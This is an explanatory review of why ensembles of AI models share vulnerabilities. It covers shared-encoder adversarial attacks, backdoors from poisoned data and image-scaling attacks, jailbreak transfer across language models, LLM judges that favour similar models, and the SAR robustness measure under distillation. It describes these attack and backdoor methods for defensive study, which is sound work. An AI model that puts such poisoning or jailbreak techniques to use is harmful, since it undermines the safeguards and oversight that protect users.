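Developers often build several classifiers on one pretrained encoder. Let φ be the shared encoder and hⱼ the part that belongs to member j, so that the member's output is hⱼ(φ(x)). Suppose an attacker alters a picture x into x′ so that the encoder gives it the same features as z, an ordinary picture from another class. Then

hⱼ(φ(x′)) = hⱼ(φ(z)) for every member j

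If a shared encoder gives an altered picture the same features as another picture z, every member treats the two alike, whatever its own design or training. The attacker needs to know only the encoder, which may be free to download. A small alteration usually can't produce an exact match, but the members may all fail even if the features are merely close. Only using different encoders addresses this weakness, and it helps only if no single input fools enough of them at once.

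Evidence from language models supports the concern, although it comes from whole models rather than ensembles built on one encoder. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, two models that shared an initial training run were vulnerable to almost the same jailbreaks. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found a similar overlap in ordinary mistakes. A vision-language version of Llama and a related text-only version chose the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong.

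Schaeffer and colleagues found that an image made to jailbreak one vision-language model usually failed on others, even those with the same vision encoder. They searched for images that changed one model's final answer, and did not try to change the encoder's features in a way every model would misread. An attack may therefore not transfer between models that share an encoder, but sharing one gives an attacker a single component to study instead of several.

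### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also act before training by poisoning the data that all the members will learn from, which means adding harmful examples to it. One form of poisoning creates a backdoor, so that a model works normally until a chosen pattern appears in its input and then gives the answer the attacker wants.

Image resizing makes poisoned training images harder to notice. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) applies the resizing attack to training data. A person reviewing the images at full size sees ordinary pictures, but the model learns from the altered versions that appear after shrinking.

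Using different architectures offers little protection here, because the pattern predicts the attacker's label in the training data and any member able to recognise the pattern can learn the connection. The members may all perform well on clean test images, so their accuracy on those images does not reveal the problem.

Dividing the training data among the members helps. If each of nine members trains on a separate ninth of the collection, a single poisoned picture reaches only one member, and an attacker has to corrupt at least five parts to control a majority. This guarantee holds however the poisoned pictures are designed. But each member learns from far less data and will probably be less accurate, and an attacker who can scatter poisoned pictures throughout the collection will reach all nine parts. The guarantee fails if the members start from the same backdoored pretrained model.

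### The aggregation rule or the judge

Every ensemble needs a rule for combining its members' outputs into one decision. A poor rule can let one member that has been fooled overrule the others, as averaging does when that member is confident enough. It can also make an ensemble look stronger than it is, as CrossMax did by hiding gradients. But a program that only counts votes is not trained on data, so an attacker has to fool the members themselves.

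A language model that chooses between the members' answers can itself make mistakes, and adding members does not make it any harder to fool. If it approves a harmful answer, the system gives that answer even if most members would have refused.

A model that judges an ensemble's answers can also share its members' mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked nine language models to mark the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct solutions. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the team adjusted for differences in accuracy. One Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%.

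Kim and colleagues explain part of this effect. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer, so it overrates weaker models that make the same mistakes. It also underrates stronger models, because it rejects their correct answers on questions it gets wrong itself. Choosing a judge from another developer reduces this bias but does not remove it. Both studies measured ordinary mistakes, so they do not show how easily an attacker could fool a judge.

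### Counting the attacks that defeat a pool

A designer who built the whole system can easily list its shared parts. They are harder to find when the members come from different companies that may have used the same data, tools or teacher model. In that case, one can attack the models and count how many different inputs it takes to defeat them.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, a preprint from October 2026, propose a measure of this kind. For a pool of M models, systemic adversarial robustness, or SAR, is

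SAR = (smallest number of inputs that together defeat a chosen share of the models) / M

Each input must stay within the attacker's limits, and a model counts as defeated if at least one input works on it. A low SAR means a few inputs defeat much of the pool. If no set of inputs defeats the chosen share, SAR is 1.

Suppose a pool has ten models and an attacker has found three inputs.

| Input | Models it defeats |
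|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 |
| C | 4, 5, 6, 9, 10 |

Input A alone defeats six of the ten models, so SAR for a 60% share is 1/10 = 0.1. Inputs B and C together defeat all ten, so SAR for the whole pool is 2/10 = 0.2. If each input defeated only one model, the attacker would need ten inputs, and SAR for the whole pool would be 1. Testing each model separately would not distinguish these two pools, because the attacker can defeat every model in both.

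SAR also shows whether a majority vote is at risk. If a single input defeats more than half of the models, as input A does in the example, it can also defeat the vote. If there are only two possible answers, the vote is certain to fail, because the defeated models all give the same wrong answer.

Nobody can list every input for a real pool, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimate SAR by searching for one input that defeats as many models as possible, setting those models aside, and repeating the search on the rest. In the example, this method would pick A first and then need both B and C, giving an estimate of 0.3 instead of 0.2.

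If every search finds the best available input, a theorem guarantees that the estimated SAR for all ten models is at most 1 + ln 10, or about 3.3, times the true value. No theorem limits the error when a weak search misses inputs. The true SAR can't be higher than the estimate, so the pool may be easier to defeat than it appears.

### Diverse digits and distilled language models

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested whether diversity raises SAR by building three pools of 20 classifiers for MNIST digits. The models in the low-diversity pool differed only in their starting parameters. Those in the medium-diversity pool also differed in their training samples, image alterations and other training settings, and those in the high-diversity pool differed in architecture as well. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, the high-diversity pool had a substantially higher SAR than the other two, and its SAR remained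 higher at larger budgets.

This result fits the case for architectural diversity, but the comparison doesn't separate diversity from the type of network used. The low- and medium-diversity pools contained only simple fully connected networks, while 16 of the 20 models in the high-diversity pool were convolutional. Convolutional networks may be harder to fool on this task even when they are similar to each other. Testing a pool of 20 similar convolutional networks would have shown how much of the advantage came from mixing architectures.

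The team then studied distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, called the teacher. They used one pool of eight language models from five developers and another of five Qwen models and one Llama model. They trained the models on outputs from DeepSeek-R1 and then on those from Claude Opus. At each stage, they searched for strings that made the models answer harmful requests. The table gives the mean number of attacks needed, which is the estimated SAR multiplied by the pool size.

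| Models to defeat | Before distillation | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| Five of the eight | 2.72 | 1.90 | 1.80 |
| All six | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Four of the six | 1.62 | 1.60 | 1.08 |

Training on one teacher's outputs made both pools easier to defeat, and a second round made them easier still. The effects differed greatly in size, with DeepSeek-R1 accounting for most of the loss of robustness in the larger pool and Claude Opus for most of it in the smaller one. By the end, little more than one attack on average was enough to defeat four of the six models, so a majority vote would offer almost no protection.

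### Shared weakness or weaker members?

The number of attacks needed to defeat every model can fall because the models have come to share weaknesses, or because each has become easier to defeat. Suppose eight models fail independently, and each new attack defeats any given model with probability 0.4. Defeating all eight takes 5.8 attacks on average. If the probability rises to 0.5, the average falls by 24%, to 4.4. This is almost the same as the fall in the larger pool after the first round of distillation, even though the eight models share no weakness.

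The scoring can exaggerate the effect of one weak model. Suppose one string defeats seven models and nothing defeats the eighth. Since the attacker cannot defeat the whole pool, SAR for all eight models is 1, which counts as eight attacks. If training then makes the eighth model vulnerable to a string of its own, the count drops from eight to two, although the models share no more weaknesses than before.

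Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence for shared weakness. In a pool of ten small language models, SAR for 85% of the pool fell by 15.0% during distillation, while the models' individual robustness fell by only 5.3%. This suggests that the models share weaknesses, but SAR can fall faster than individual robustness even when failures are independent. In the example above, the chance that a model withstands an attack fell from 60% to 50%, a drop of 17%, while the number of attacks fell by 24%.

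The digit experiments give stronger evidence. When the team trained its 20 diverse classifiers on labels from a single teacher network, far fewer attacks were enough to defeat 85% of the pool, although each individual model was about as hard to defeat as before. At least for small classifiers, sharing a teacher seems to have made the models' weaknesses more alike.

For the language models, it is still unclear whether the common teacher caused the fall in the number of attacks. The six models in the smaller pool had no safety training at the start, and learning to give full, detailed answers may have made them more likely to give harmful ones. A model also counts as already defeated if it answers the harmful request without any attack. Training each model on a different teacher's outputs would be a useful control. If the number of attacks fell just as far, the common teacher would not be the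 cause.

The figures also depend on the attack and on the classifier used to label answers as harmful. The team reports the same trends with other attack methods, so the direction of the change is more credible than its exact size.

### When models make the same ordinary mistakes

For each pair of language models, Kim and colleagues took the multiple-choice questions that both had answered incorrectly and measured how often the wrong answers matched.

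| Data | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

In the Hugging Face data, sharing a company was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement between models, and sharing a base architecture with 7.6 points more. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when their companies and architectures differed. A designer who picks the most accurate model from each of several developers may therefore get less diversity than the number of developers suggests.

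Comparing models of different accuracy is difficult, because two very good models agree on most questions simply by being right. Goel and colleagues correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models are each right on 70% of questions with four options. By chance, both would be right on 49% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 3%, so they would agree on 52%. If they actually agree on 64%, CAPA is (0.64 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.25. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so two nearly undecided models that pick different answers do not count as completely disagreeing.

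Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. CAPA, which measures how similar models' mistakes are, was higher among the more accurate models. A preliminary analysis suggested that harder questions were not the main cause, and that switching to a different architecture, such as Mamba, might not be enough to reverse the trend. They warn that the trend could weaken juries of language models, since a jury adds little if its members make the same mistakes. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the study does not establish why the mistakes converge.

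Models that make similar mistakes can affect people even when nobody combines them in an ensemble. This can happen under algorithmic monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same model and got the same ranking, 75% would get none. Not all of this agreement is error, since every firm may be right to reject an unsuitable applicant.

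Agreement on ordinary mistakes is a poor measure of shared adversarial weakness. Two models may give the same answer and both be marked wrong because the question is misleading or the answer key is incorrect, yet still need different attacks. Models with no mistakes in common on a test set may also fail together under a joint attack. Both kinds of failure can have common causes, such as the same base model or training data, but a low CAPA score does not remove the need to test all the models together against an attack.
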